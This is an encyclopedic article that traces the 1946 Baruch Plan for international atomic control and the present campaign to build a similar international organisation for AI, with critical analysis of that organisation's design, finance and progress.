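# International control of AI and digital communications on the model of the Baruch Plan

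## Background: the 1946 plan to control atomic energy

Since 2023 the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative, Rufo Guerreschi's campaign, has called for states to create by treaty one intergovernmental organisation, with its own staff and powers, to manage AI and digital communications for the global public good. Its main concerns are frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time) and superintelligence (AI that would greatly exceed human ability in nearly all intellectual work). The proposal is based on the Baruch Plan, under which the United States offered in June 1946 to hand the dangerous parts of atomic energy to an international authority.

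Diplomats of the time used "international control" to mean that a body acting for many states would hold the authority over atomic energy that each state would otherwise hold for itself. This aim predated the 1946 plan. On 15 November 1945, three months after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, President Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada declared that there was no adequate military defence against atomic weapons and that no single nation could keep a monopoly of them. In December, the American, British and Soviet foreign ministers met in Moscow and proposed a United Nations commission on atomic energy. The General Assembly created it on 24 January 1946 in its first resolution, *Establishment of a Commission to Deal with the Problems Raised* (1946), with 47 members in favour and four not voting.

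The UN Atomic Energy Commission was a different body from the US agency of similar name. According to *Atomic Energy Commission*, a summary in the journal *International Organization*, it had one representative from each state on the Security Council, plus Canada, and it reported to the Council. Reporting to the Council mattered because any of its five permanent members (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could block a decision on anything except procedure by voting against it. The General Assembly asked the commission for proposals on exchanging basic scientific information, confining atomic energy to peaceful uses, removing atomic weapons from national arsenals, and protecting states that kept the rules against those that broke them.

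The United States needed a position to bring to these talks. A committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, gave the work to five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company. The others were J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, and three executives from New Jersey Bell Telephone, Monsanto and General Electric. The consultants at first expected only to list alternatives with their strengths and limits, but after seven weeks, which included visits to Los Alamos and the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, they agreed on a single plan. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) presented it as "a place to begin, a foundation on which to build". The document soon became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

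### Why the plan starts from uranium

When a very heavy atomic nucleus splits, it releases energy and neutrons, particles that can split other nuclei. If enough of the neutrons do so, the process sustains itself as a chain reaction, at a steady rate in a reactor (called a "pile" in 1946) or almost instantly in a bomb. Uranium is the only usefully abundant natural substance that can sustain a chain reaction. Thorium cannot do so alone, but someone who already has a fair amount of uranium can use a chain reaction to turn thorium into an atomic explosive. The consultants therefore wanted to control thorium too, in case some uranium escaped control. Geologists told them that rich deposits of either metal form only under special conditions, which limited the area anyone would have to watch.

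The consultants also considered fusion, the joining of very light nuclei that powers the sun, and judged that nobody would achieve it on earth in the foreseeable future. The forecast soon proved wrong for weapons, as the United States tested a hydrogen device in 1952 and the Soviet Union did so in 1953. Uranium remained the choke point, though, because a hydrogen bomb needs a fission bomb to set it off, and a fission bomb needs uranium or material made using uranium.

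The harder problem was that nuclear electricity and bombs share most of their supply chain. Natural uranium is more than 99 per cent uranium-238 and less than one per cent uranium-235, the kind that splits readily. A bomb-maker can separate out the uranium-235, as the plants at Oak Ridge did, or run a reactor in which uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and ends up as plutonium, also an explosive, as at Hanford in Washington State. A Hanford-type reactor also gives off a great deal of heat, which can be used to generate electricity. A government that builds one for power therefore also acquires bomb material, and an observer who sees only the reactor cannot tell whether the government wanted the power or the bomb material.

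Barnard and colleagues concluded that a treaty that only outlawed the bomb would depend on each government's word about its intentions. They doubted that inspections could make up for this weakness. By one estimate, guarding against diversion at a single uranium-separation plant under national management would take 300 inspectors. These inspectors would be foreigners, and they would have to check people as well as meters.

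The consultants' solution was to change what counted as a violation. If only an international body may mine uranium, a national mine is illegal whatever its owner says it is for, and its discovery is a warning even without proof of how the ore would have been used. The same holds for a plutonium reactor. The consultants admitted that a state might still hide something, but they thought the whole effort from mine to bomb was too large, and required equipment too distinctive, for a state to conceal on a threatening scale. The plan depended on this judgement about the technology of 1946.

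### What the Atomic Development Authority would have done

The consultants named their international body the Atomic Development Authority. It would be a United Nations agency with its own treaty charter and a staff from many countries. It could own property, mine, manufacture, do research, license, inspect and sell. Its functions, as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report describes them, start with the mining of raw materials.

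The Authority would own or lease every deposit of uranium or thorium large enough to be useful. It would run all the mines and refineries, hold the stockpiles, and sell by-products such as vanadium and radium through ordinary commercial channels. Its geologists would survey the world continuously to find new deposits and to learn where illegal mining might be possible. The consultants hoped that the surveys would become less intrusive as they ruled regions out, but the Authority would keep a permanent right to return to any region if new knowledge gave it a reason. Several awkward questions remained open, including how to compensate the owners of reserves and which mines to work when the world did not need all their output.

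The Authority would also own and operate the plants that separated uranium-235 or made plutonium, which the consultants thought were the most dangerous. Because the plutonium reactors would produce large amounts of heat, the Authority would become a considerable power producer. The existing reactors ran too cool to generate electricity, however, so developing a better design would be one of its first research tasks. In choosing sites, the Authority would have to consider where people needed the by-product power, but also distribute the plants among nations so that no government would gain a decisive advantage by seizing those on its own soil.

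In research, the Authority's only monopoly would have been on the study of atomic explosives. The consultants wanted it to be the first to learn of any discovery that made a safe material dangerous, which was part of their case for combining development with control. They wanted to leave the rest of the field as open as possible to universities, companies and national laboratories. They also proposed that states make many of the radioactive isotopes for medicine and industry themselves, specifically to keep the Authority from growing too big.

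States would carry out the safer activities under a licence and a lease from the Authority. A government that wanted a research reactor would submit the design, take the Authority's advice on it, and lease the fuel. Because the Authority still owned the fuel, its staff would have a reason to be in the building. The conditions for power reactors were stricter. The design could include no place to insert uranium or thorium, since these would breed new explosive material, and any iron or lead in the structure had to be impossible to remove. The Authority would deal with governments and leave them to deal with their own companies.

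The consultants put inspection last and kept it modest, although most people in 1946 imagined it as the centre of any control system. They foresaw systematic, large-scale inspection only for raw materials. Elsewhere they expected the Authority's staff to learn what they needed in the course of other work. A scientist visiting a licensed laboratory would also act as an inspector, and an engineer advising a power station would see how its operators ran it. The Authority could also make its own plants easy to audit, and might refuse to mine a deposit if the accounts would be too hard to check.

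### The line between dangerous and non-dangerous work

The plan needed a rule for deciding what the Authority must monopolise. Barnard and colleagues started from the three problems that anyone making an atomic weapon has to solve: getting the raw material, producing enough uranium-235 or plutonium of sufficient quality, and turning that into a weapon. They classed an activity as dangerous if it solved even one of these problems, or could do so after subtle alterations. A uranium mine therefore counted as dangerous even in a country with no reactors, because it supplied the raw material.

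Under that test, the Authority's monopoly covered prospecting for, mining and refining uranium (and, to a lesser extent, thorium); enriching uranium; running reactors that make plutonium and the plants that extract it; and research on explosives. States and their citizens could use radioactive tracers in medicine and science without any safety-based limit. They could also run small reactors whose power was too low to produce a significant amount of explosive material.

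Large power reactors were the borderline case. The consultants were willing to leave reactors of 100,000 to 1,000,000 kilowatts under national control if the fuel was "denatured", or mixed with a substance that made it unusable for bombs but not for power. A government that seized the fuel would have to shut the reactor down, clean the fuel of radioactive waste, remove the denaturant and build a weapons plant. The consultants estimated that it would take two or three years to produce a small number of bombs. National power could never be fully independent, however, because only dangerous plants could make the fuel. For each kilowatt from a safe reactor, about one kilowatt would come from a dangerous one, so the Authority would own roughly half of the world's atomic power.

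Denaturing was the weakest part of the scheme. The consultants conceded that a state with the engineers could undo it in an installation smaller than Oak Ridge or Hanford, and that future discoveries might make denatured material usable as it was. Three months later Baruch told the UN commission that the public seemed to have overrated denaturing. To guard against such errors, the consultants proposed that the Authority keep re-examining the line between safe and dangerous activities, with the power to move it in either direction. They acknowledged that they had not settled how the Authority would take back an activity that states had already built up.

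In the letter that accompanies the plan, Acheson's committee described how the Authority would receive these powers in stages, first over raw materials, then over production plants and finally over explosives. The United States would disclose its secrets in the same order, with the construction of the bomb last. Even the first disclosures, which other governments would need in order to judge the proposal, might save a well-equipped country as much as a year in a five-year bomb programme. The United States would have to stop making bombs at some stage, but the committee left the date to the American government. The order of these steps was later disputed.

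### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised several administrations, to present the American proposal. Baruch addressed the first meeting of the UN commission on 14 June 1946. Most of the fourteen points in his speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), come from the consultants, including the monopoly on dangerous work, the licences for everything else, the movable line between the two, and the world survey of ores. His main additions concerned what would happen to a state that broke the rules.

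The consultants had counted on early warning. A violation would show itself soon enough for other nations, alone or together, to take whatever action they thought right. Baruch wanted the treaty itself to settle the consequences in advance, with penalties "as immediate and certain in their execution as possible" for five offences:

1. illegally possessing or using an atomic bomb;
2. illegally possessing or separating material suitable for one;
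3. seizing a plant or other property that the Authority owned or had licensed;
4. wilfully interfering with the Authority's activities;
5. creating or running a dangerous project without a licence from the Authority, or contrary to its terms.

Baruch did not specify the penalties for violations, saying only that they could be as serious as the nations wished. He suggested that individuals as well as states might be held responsible, on the principles the Allies were then applying to German leaders at Nuremberg.

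Baruch wanted to stop the permanent members of the Security Council from vetoing penalties for violations. Under the UN Charter, the Council could punish a state only if all five permanent members agreed, so any of them could protect itself or a friend. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements", Baruch told the commission, adding that he was concerned with the veto only as it affected atomic energy. His reason was that a government that seized one of the plants the Authority was to build around the world might produce a bomb within twelve months, or much sooner if it had prepared in secret. He thought this left too little time for a long debate about how to respond.

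Baruch's other departures drew less attention. The consultants had insisted that the Authority own or lease uranium deposits, but Baruch asked for "dominion" over them, the exact form of which would depend on each deposit's geology and economics. He required the Authority to have managerial control of dangerous plants and to own what they produced. He was also more definite about what the United States would do in return. It would stop making bombs, dispose of its existing ones under the terms of the treaty and give the Authority full information on producing atomic energy, but only after the control system was working and the punishments were in place.

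### Gromyko's convention

The Soviet Union replied five days later, on 19 June, when its representative, Andrei Gromyko, read out a draft treaty of a quite different kind. Canada and Britain had already supported the American approach, and China, Brazil and Mexico did so at the same meeting. *The USSR Proposes Disarmament* (Potyarkin and Kortunov, 1986), a documentary collection from a Moscow publishing house, prints the full text of the draft, which has eight short articles.

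The parties would promise never to use atomic weapons, to forbid anyone to make or store them, and to destroy all their stocks, finished or unfinished, within three months of the treaty taking effect. A breach would count as a grave crime against humanity, and each state would have six months to pass laws punishing violators severely. The treaty would last indefinitely. It would take effect once the Security Council had approved it and half the signatories, including the Council's permanent members, had ratified it.

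Gromyko's draft provides for no inspectors and no international owner, and it leaves punishment to national law. In June 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, so the duty to destroy stocks would have fallen on it alone. However, Gromyko also proposed two committees, according to a cable Australian diplomats sent that evening, *Australian Delegation, United Nations, to Department of External Affairs* (1946). One would deal with the exchange of scientific information and the other with preventing harmful uses of atomic energy. The second was to study policing and sanctions as well as draft treaties like his own.

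He disagreed with the Americans about sequence and purpose, and he explained his position most fully two years later, at the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948). He argued that states should first decide to prohibit atomic weapons, since control made sense only as a way of carrying out that decision. He answered the objection that a state might sign the ban and then break it by saying that the same was true of any international agreement, yet states still made agreements and could not have normal relations without them. The reply is fair, but it does not address Baruch's point about time, because a state that discovers a broken trade agreement usually has time to negotiate, while one that discovers a broken atomic ban might not.

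### Three reports and a deadlock

The UN Atomic Energy Commission spent the second half of 1946 in committees. Its scientists produced a technical report, and the *First Report of the Atomic Energy Commission to the Security Council* (1946) adopted their conclusion that uranium and thorium "play a unique role in the domain of atomic energy". The commission thus accepted the American premise, set out in the Acheson-Lilienthal analysis, on this point.

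On 5 December Baruch introduced a resolution containing the political principles of his plan and pressed for a decision before the end of the year. Gromyko stopped taking part in the debate on 17 December, saying he needed more time for study. On the afternoon of 30 December the commission voted ten to none in favour, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (Kihss, 1946), a report in the New York Herald Tribune, called it a historic agreement and a triumph for the American plan.

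The ten approved a document that recommended a single comprehensive treaty. An international agency would control atomic energy through accounting, inspection, supervision, management and licensing, and would run the plants that made nuclear fuel. The treaty would outlaw national atomic weapons and specify what counted as a violation, and no veto could protect a wilful violator. A grave violation might give other states a right to act in self-defence.

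The Australian Delegation to the United Nations cabled home that Gromyko objected to the report because it did not place the control system specifically within the Security Council, because its veto clause amounted to a revision of the Charter, and because prohibition ought to come first. Kihss reported that Gromyko accepted majority voting for the daily decisions of inspectors but rejected the loss of the veto over punishment.

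In March 1947 the Security Council asked the commission to continue its work and prepare a draft treaty. The Soviet Union then set out its own idea of control in proposals dated 11 June 1947, which Potyarkin and Kortunov also reprint. An International Control Commission would inspect mines and atomic plants periodically, and could hold special inspections when it suspected a breach of the ban. Its inspectors would have access to any of these sites and could weigh, measure and analyse the materials there. It would also have laboratories for peaceful research. But the plants would remain in national hands, and the Control Commission could respond to a violation only by making recommendations to the Security Council, where the veto applied. The proposals offered much more than the convention of the year before, but were still very close to the arrangement that the American consultants had considered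 first and rejected.

Three control bodies with similar names were now under discussion. The UN Atomic Energy Commission's *Index to the Three Reports of the Commission* (1949) lists them as the "Atomic development authority" of the American proposal, the "International control agency" of the commission's majority, and the "International control commission" of the Soviet proposal.

The majority worked out what its agency would do in a second report, which the commission adopted on 10 and 11 September 1947. Poland abstained again, but this time the Soviet Union voted against, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *United Nations Atomic Energy News* (1947) noted. The commission still had no treaty text, and eight months later it gave up on writing one. The UN Atomic Energy Commission's *Third Report of the Atomic Energy Commission to the Security Council* (1948), dated 17 May, opens by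 stating that the commission "has reached an impasse". After almost two years of work, the members believed they had made the essentials of a control plan clear, but they could not turn them into a draft treaty.

The Security Council took up the third report in June 1948. The State Department (1948) had instructed its UN representative to seek approval of all three reports. If the Soviet Union vetoed that resolution, a friendly delegation was to move a second one that only sent the reports on to the General Assembly. The United States also wanted the debate finished before July, when Ukraine and then the Soviet Union would chair the Council. On 22 June nine members voted to approve the reports, but the Soviet Union vetoed the resolution, and Ukraine also voted against it. Canada then moved the second resolution, which passed by nine votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Ukraine abstaining.

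The General Assembly supported the majority plan, resolving on 4 November 1948 that the commission's reports contained the basis for an effective system of control. The commission resumed work in 1949 with the same disagreement unresolved. Its working committee spent the first half of June on a new Soviet draft resolution. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on these meetings, the committee decided on 15 June, by seven votes to two with two abstentions, that further discussion of proposals which UN bodies had already rejected would serve no useful purpose. It also declared, by eight votes to two with one abstention, that further study would be useless until the six sponsors of the Assembly's resolution had met and reported a basis for agreement. The Soviet Union and Ukraine voted against both decisions.

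The commission suspended its work at the end of July 1949. On 29 August the Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb. In November 1951 the United States, Britain and France were still offering the majority plan as the basis for atomic control, unless someone could devise a system at least as effective. The Soviet Union again rejected it. The General Assembly dissolved the commission in January 1952.

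An international atomic agency was later created on a smaller scale than the 1946 plan proposed. President Eisenhower suggested one to the General Assembly in December 1953, and the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency entered into force on 29 July 1957. The agency helps states use atomic energy peacefully and applies safeguards, which means that it checks their accounts of nuclear material and inspects the facilities covered by their agreements with it. Mines, reactors and enrichment plants belong to states or companies, which need no licence from the agency to run them. When the agency's governing board finds that a state has broken its obligations, it reports the case to the Security Council, where the five permanent members still have a veto.

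## The proposal for one AI organisation with three agencies

When people began debating international control again in 2023, this time of AI, many took the International Atomic Energy Agency as their model. Three founders of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, proposed an equivalent for superintelligence that spring, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, soon backed the idea, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Guerreschi, an Italian activist and technology entrepreneur, thought such an agency would be welcome but much too weak, and went back to the Baruch Plan of 1946 instead.

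### Earlier calls for a Baruch Plan for AI

Others had made the comparison before him. In autumn 2024 the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative published a list of experts' "calls for the Baruch Plan for AI" from 2014 to 2024. Some of the entries are weaker than that heading suggests.

The earliest is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom discusses the Baruch Plan and the Soviet refusal of it mainly as history, while asking whether a country with a decisive technological lead would use that lead to set up a single world authority. The campaign, however, says he presented the plan as a positive scenario for governing AI.

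According to the list, the British investor Ian Hogarth, who later chaired the UK's AI Safety Institute, also called for the plan in 2018 as a solution to AI governance. His essay *AI Nationalism* (2018) is mostly a forecast that machine learning would push governments into an arms race in which they would subsidise national champions and block foreign takeovers. He called nationalism "a dangerous path" and looked ahead to a period of cooperation in which countries would treat AI as "a global public good", an idea close to Guerreschi's aim.

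Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, drew an analogy in 2023 between the Baruch Plan and the need for countries to coordinate against the spread of harmful AI. The campaign says he "suggested the Baruch Plan for AI", which is a much stronger claim.

The evidence for the remaining names is the campaign's own account. It says that Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, who drew lessons from the Baruch Plan in a 2021 paper, endorsed the plan as an inspiration. It also reports that Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, suggested the plan as a possible solution in a December 2023 interview, and that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio called it an "important avenue to explore" in July 2024, which recommends only studying it. Tallinn did more, since his Survival and Flourishing Fund later provided the seed money for the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI (2026), the alliance of NGOs through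 which Guerreschi now runs the campaign.

In *Persuading Trump of a Proper US-China-Led AI Treaty* (early 2026), Guerreschi made clear that the influential people he counted as supporters of the model were not members of his coalition, though he wrote that they had "independently called for or endorsed" the model. Several well-informed people found the comparison useful, but the campaign does not list any of them as supporting an organisation with three agencies.

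### The case for a single powerful organisation

Supporters argue first that a ban on dangerous AI protects nobody if one capable state or company ignores it. Guerreschi (2023) predicted in *Towards an Open Transnational Constituent Assembly for AI and Digital Communications* that Russia, Japan, Israel and even large private groups could build globally dangerous systems within a few years by drawing on open-source research. He concluded that the rules would have to bind nearly every country, and that most countries would follow strict rules only if they had a real part in making them.

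Guerreschi also argued that whoever defines the safety controls on AI helps decide who profits from it. If the United States and China wrote the rules alone, they would gain a commercial advantage over everyone they policed. He thought this made AI unlike nuclear technology, but the American consultants of 1946 faced much the same problem, because the plants they wanted to put under international ownership would also have produced about half of the world's atomic power.

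The campaign answers the objection that a world body would concentrate power by arguing that power over AI is heading for concentration anyway. The *Open Call for the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative (v.3)* (2024), issued by the Trustless Computing Association, the Geneva non-profit that Guerreschi leads, predicts that without such a body, one, two or a handful of states and their security agencies will try to control both the risks and the benefits of AI. Guerreschi believes this happened with nuclear weapons, when the intelligence services of a few powerful countries did much to stop their spread, outside any treaty and with little accountability to anyone else. The first version of Guerreschi's *Harnessing AI Risk* (June 2023) concludes that the world does not need a new surveillance apparatus and should "deeply democratize the existing one".

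The same text explains why he wanted more than a copy of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Twelve self-selected countries negotiated that agency's statute. States could leave non-proliferation treaties with few consequences by accusing one another of cheating, since no body had clear authority to rule on the accusation. He also blamed the agency's weakness for the American claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003. That example needs correcting, because the agency's inspectors told the Security Council that March that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The example still supports his case, because the invasion went ahead despite this finding.

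A body that only forbids things would give smaller states little reason to join, so the campaign borrows a bargain from the nuclear agreements. States without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them in return for a promise of access to peaceful nuclear technology. Under the AI proposal, members would accept the bans and receive a share in a jointly owned laboratory that builds leading AI. The campaign hopes this would eventually attract the superpowers too, because AI that everyone could safely use would create so much wealth that hoarding it would matter less.

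In April 2024 the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative's *Submittal to Future of Life Institute's "Call for proposed designs"* described the future organisation as possibly a "beneficial, federal, democratic and resilient singleton". "Singleton" is Bostrom's word for a world in which a single authority makes the highest-level decisions and has no rival. Such a body could hold AI research to a cautious pace, since nobody outside it would be free to move faster. The campaign combines this with the principle of subsidiarity, under which the organisation would take only those powers that states, communities and individuals could not reliably exercise themselves.

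Guerreschi wrote in the first version that the new bodies might fail to prevent superintelligence, might turn into "a sort of global dictatorship or oligarchy", or might bring on a nuclear conflict if a powerful country opposed them. His main safeguard was the quality of the founding process, with a new assembly every ten years or so to repair the charter. A good founding makes later abuse less likely, but if the organisation went wrong in its second year, the next assembly might be about eight years away.

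Guerreschi also reasons that if Washington and Moscow could both propose radical cooperation in 1946, their successors might do so for AI. He describes Gromyko's proposal as even more ambitious than Baruch's, with total nuclear disarmament and the centralisation of nuclear energy. But the Soviet proposals never included an international owner, so only the United States had offered anything like the organisation Guerreschi wants.

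He has said that the attempt would be worth making even with a one per cent chance of success. This is a reply to people who call the plan unrealistic, but it does not address the concerns of those who fear what the organisation might do if it succeeded.

### What each agency would do

The proposal divides the work among an AI Safety Agency, a Global Public Benefit AI Lab and an IT Security Agency. The Harnessing AI Risk Initiative set out their mandates in spring 2024.

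The AI Safety Agency would set global safety standards and enforce a ban on developing, training, deploying or researching dangerous AI, to guard against loss of human control and severe abuse by states or private groups. In the 2023 versions, it would also coordinate national intelligence agencies to prevent misuse.

In June 2023, Guerreschi proposed that the organisation ban dangerous AI by permitting only "human-controllable AI". He defined this as systems with an estimated risk below one in a million, over the next hundred years, of causing human extinction or a severe catastrophe through loss of control or through control by rogue humans. He compared this with the risk of a supervolcano eruption and allowed that states might agree on some other tiny number. He did not explain how to estimate the risk. Classifying a system as dangerous would depend on a forecast about machines that nobody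 had built yet, whereas the consultants of 1946 could classify a uranium mine as dangerous by what it produced.

By April 2024 the proposal had dropped the number. One of the organisation's first tasks would now be to adopt a "measurable, arbitrary definition" of safe AI and update it regularly, on the reasoning that nobody could prove perfect safety and that demanding it would mean losing most of the benefits. This resembles the movable line in the 1946 plan, and it would give whoever updates the definition a great deal of power over the industry.

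Guerreschi accepted that the limit would mean giving up some of AI's benefits. He wrote that human-controllable AI would not cure every cancer or solve climate change, but could still transform robotics, transport and health. He pointed to American civil aviation, where, by his figures, passenger numbers rose from 6,000 in 1929 to 1.2 million in 1938 despite strict safety rules.

The Lab would build advanced AI jointly for the member states. The IT Security Agency would develop and certify secure technology for diplomatic communications, the controls of the most capable AI, and other critical systems such as social media. Guerreschi's association had promoted a certification body for secure technology for years before it took up AI, and the campaign says the IT Security Agency is this body under a new name.

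### How the design changed

In June 2023 the proposal was for three organisations. Guerreschi wrote that a single one was possible, but he preferred three "under a common governance framework" because separating their powers would provide some checks and balances. His second version of *Harnessing AI Risk*, from October 2023, kept the three organisations. The submission of April 2024 refers to one organisation, and the Initiative's description from that spring groups the same functions into three agencies of a single intergovernmental organisation.

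The 2024 descriptions promise "effective checks and balances" inside the new structure but do not explain why the proposal no longer includes separate organisations. This matters because three treaty bodies would each have had their own charter, and one could have refused to cooperate with another. Agencies inside one organisation would share a founding document and presumably a governing body, so their separation would depend on internal rules that the campaign has not yet written.

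The Lab's goal became less ambitious over the same period. In June 2023 it was "decisive and sustainable global supremacy" in safe AI. Member states would hand over all their advanced AI, civilian and military, along with the intellectual property and the researchers. States would make it a crime to work for dangerous AI projects abroad, and might introduce "a sort of 'conscription'" for experts. The Lab would pay its staff double their market value and be based in a neutral country, or on a large nuclear-powered ship that moved between the world's ports.

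By October, the proposal's goal was "leadership or co-leadership". By mid-2024, staff were to earn the market rate, and the proposed laws on researchers had become laws against leaking what they learned. The proposal no longer included the ship, and the Lab was to be "partly decentralised".

The wording of the ban also changed. Both 2023 versions forbade dangerous AI development outside the Lab, which implied that the Lab might do such work. The 2024 text bans dangerous AI worldwide and mentions no exception, while private companies could still develop their own AI within safety limits. The earlier wording was therefore closer to the Baruch Plan, with an international body holding a monopoly on the dangerous work. Under the later wording, the Lab would be a strong competitor in a regulated market.

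### How the Lab would work

The fullest account is the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative's *Global Public Benefit AI Lab*, written in mid-2024. It describes a consortium of states and AI companies that the states would manage democratically. Any state or company could join, and the first seven to do so would get considerable but temporary economic and decision-making advantages. Profits would go to member states and directly to their citizens.

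The campaign compares the Lab with CERN, the European physics laboratory, and ITER, a $20 billion international project to build an experimental fusion reactor. Governments fund both because the returns are distant and uncertain. The Lab would work on technology that already sells, so the campaign thinks private investors could supply most of the money.

They would do so through project finance, a method common for dams and power stations. Lenders and investors fund a single project and expect repayment from its future income, with little claim on the sponsors' other assets. To make that income credible, member states and client companies would sign contracts to license or buy the Lab's products before the products existed. The campaign proposes raising the money from sovereign wealth funds, pension funds and international private finance. Income would come from licensing technology, leasing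 computing infrastructure, selling services directly and issuing certificates of compliance.

Project finance suits long-lasting assets such as dams, whose revenue can repay lenders over decades, but AI chips lose their value in a few years. Data & Society's *The Big AI State* (2026) quotes the finance analyst Advait Arun warning about the AI industry's "structurally compressed profits and rapidly depreciating collateral". The Lab's lenders would face the same problem and would also have to accept an untested multinational owner. The advance contracts would help, but they would leave member governments with much of the risk that project finance was supposed to pass to investors.

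The campaign would issue investors non-voting shares that pay a return, to keep them from steering the Lab. Yet in the same document it promises early investors "decision-making influence" as well as economic advantages. At the time, it was inviting early investments of $50,000 to $300,000. Promising influence is understandable for a project with no money, but it conflicts with the purpose of the non-voting shares.

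Private AI companies would contribute staff, expertise and part of their intellectual property. In return they would get a share of the revenue, backed by the advance contracts, and permanent access to the Lab's core technology. They could keep selling their own products. The campaign reasons that American companies must put shareholder value first, so it promises to design the terms to raise their market valuations. The offer is clearly attractive to a company behind in the race, but a company in the lead would be giving valuable knowledge to a consortium it did not control, in exchange for technology that might be worse than its own.

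The campaign expects researchers to come for the mission as well as the salary. It points out that people left DeepMind for OpenAI, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, because they believed the new company had a better purpose. It also proposes to publish nearly all critical software and hardware designs, except components too dangerous to release, such as the trained parameters of the most powerful models. A small group of experts chosen by states, together with independent researchers, would examine those in private, much as a parliamentary committee reviews the work of intelligence services.

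Chips are the Lab's weak point because only a few companies can design or make the processors that train the largest models, and export controls restrict who may buy them. The campaign's answer is what it calls "mutual dependency". Guerreschi's *As States Charge Towards Superintelligence, we Urgently Need a "Baruch Plan for AI"* (2024) named Taiwan, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel as states whose membership would bring unique assets. Taiwan, for example, manufactures most of the world's advanced chips, and a Dutch company makes the machines that print them. If such countries joined the Lab, the superpowers would depend on its members as much as the Lab depended on the superpowers.

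Several of these states rely on the United States for their security, Taiwan most of all, and would be reluctant to use their industries against it, so this leverage is weaker in practice than it looks on paper. The campaign has also wavered about how much independence it wants. In April 2024 it said the Lab would not seek full self-sufficiency, but by autumn it was describing a supply chain that would be "mutually dependent" at first and "eventually autonomous".

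The organisation would exist largely to prevent a loss of human control, but its founders would leave it the option of relaxing the requirement of human control, or even deliberately releasing a superintelligence. It might do so, after wide consultation, if safety research had advanced or if someone else was about to release a more dangerous system. In June 2024 Guerreschi wrote that the Lab would have a sizeable research programme on safe superintelligence for this reason. By 2026 his position had hardened, and he wrote that a treaty would be a good outcome only if, among other conditions, it reliably prevented superintelligence.

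### What the Lab would cost

The mid-2024 plan asked for at least $15 billion to start the Lab. The campaign based this figure on the cost of training leading models. It believed several American companies were planning billion-dollar training runs that year and probably ten-billion-dollar runs the next. To stay at the front, the Lab's funding would have to grow by five to ten times a year, "unless significantly more efficient and advanced AI architectures become available".

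If its funding grew fivefold a year from $15 billion, the Lab would need $75 billion in 2025 and $375 billion in 2026. At tenfold growth, it would need $150 billion and then $1.5 trillion. The campaign expected the Lab to become financially independent within three to four years. After three years, in 2027, it would need between $1.9 trillion and $15 trillion, the latter being more than a tenth of the world's annual economic output.

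No single company has spent on this scale. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together invested roughly $400 billion in data centres and other capital in 2025, and all four planned to spend more in 2026. The bottom of the Lab's range for 2026 is about equal to that combined 2025 total, which includes what the companies built for customers with no interest in advanced AI. The top of the range, for one laboratory in one year, is 30 per cent of the $5 trillion of global investment projected by J.P. Morgan and cited by Data & Society.

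The growth formula was therefore a poor forecast of what keeping up would cost. To match those companies' average spending per company in 2025, the Lab would need about $100 billion every year, which is still more than six times the original request.

The campaign's cost figures have varied. In June 2024, at about the time of the $15 billion plan, Guerreschi said the whole treaty organisation, including the Lab, would cost at least $15 billion "in the long term", and did not mention yearly growth. Around the turn of 2025, Guerreschi's funding appeal *Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI* proposed a Lab with "several hundred billion dollars". The larger sum is more realistic, but it weakens the claim that a group of smaller states could start without the superpowers. The four countries whose diplomats the campaign had consulted by spring 2024 together held $130 billion in sovereign wealth funds.

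### The campaign's size and record

The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, the organisation behind these plans, is tiny. According to its funding page in late 2026, it spends about $7,500 a month and has one full-time employee (Guerreschi), a part-time chief operating officer and no office. It reports total funding of $70,000, of which $60,000 came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in February 2025 and $10,000 from an individual donor, Ryan Kidd, that October. Guerreschi also reported in mid-2026 that the fund had awarded another $45,000, which the total does not appear to include. Volunteers have given some 2,000 hours. The coalition was asking for $30,000 to cover the next 90 days and hoped to raise about $800,000 for the following 18 months.

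It has a broad membership but a small budget. The open call of April 2024 attracted forty named individuals by July, including a former Italian defence minister, a former president of Apple Computers, and Guerreschi. The coalition that followed brought together ten NGOs, including the protest group PauseAI and a working group of the World Federalist Movement, which had earlier led the NGO campaign for the International Criminal Court. By early 2026 the coalition also had more than forty advisers.

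States have been harder to recruit. In October 2023 Guerreschi hoped that a critical mass of countries would agree by the end of 2024 on rules for electing an assembly to write the organisation's charter. In March 2024 the campaign held consultations with the UN missions of four African and South American states, three of them represented by their ambassadors. It also reported talks, which it later called "highly preliminary", with three of the five leading AI companies. By autumn 2024 it was aiming for three to seven member states by December and 15 to 30 a year later. It postponed its first full summit from June 2024 to November, then to an online meeting in December, and then to spring 2025. The results it listed in late 2026 include no member states.

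By then the campaign was seeking a deal between the United States and China instead of recruiting many states, and it measured progress differently. It had written a 356-page memo on the people who might influence President Trump's AI policy. On a tour of San Francisco and Washington in October 2025 it made more than 85 contacts, 23 of them officials at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It held a first round-table meeting in Washington in September 2026, then replaced further meetings with private consultations. It now claims "working channels" to four of the twelve people it considers most able to influence the president.

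In early 2026, one prospective donor replied to Guerreschi online, liking the idea but asking why people who were "odd and not-well-connected" should persuade the powerful. Guerreschi answered that he had grown up among the very wealthy and pointed to the meetings on his tour. Those meetings are evidence that staff at important institutions will talk to him. The campaign has not named any government or AI company that has agreed to join the organisation or pay for the Lab.

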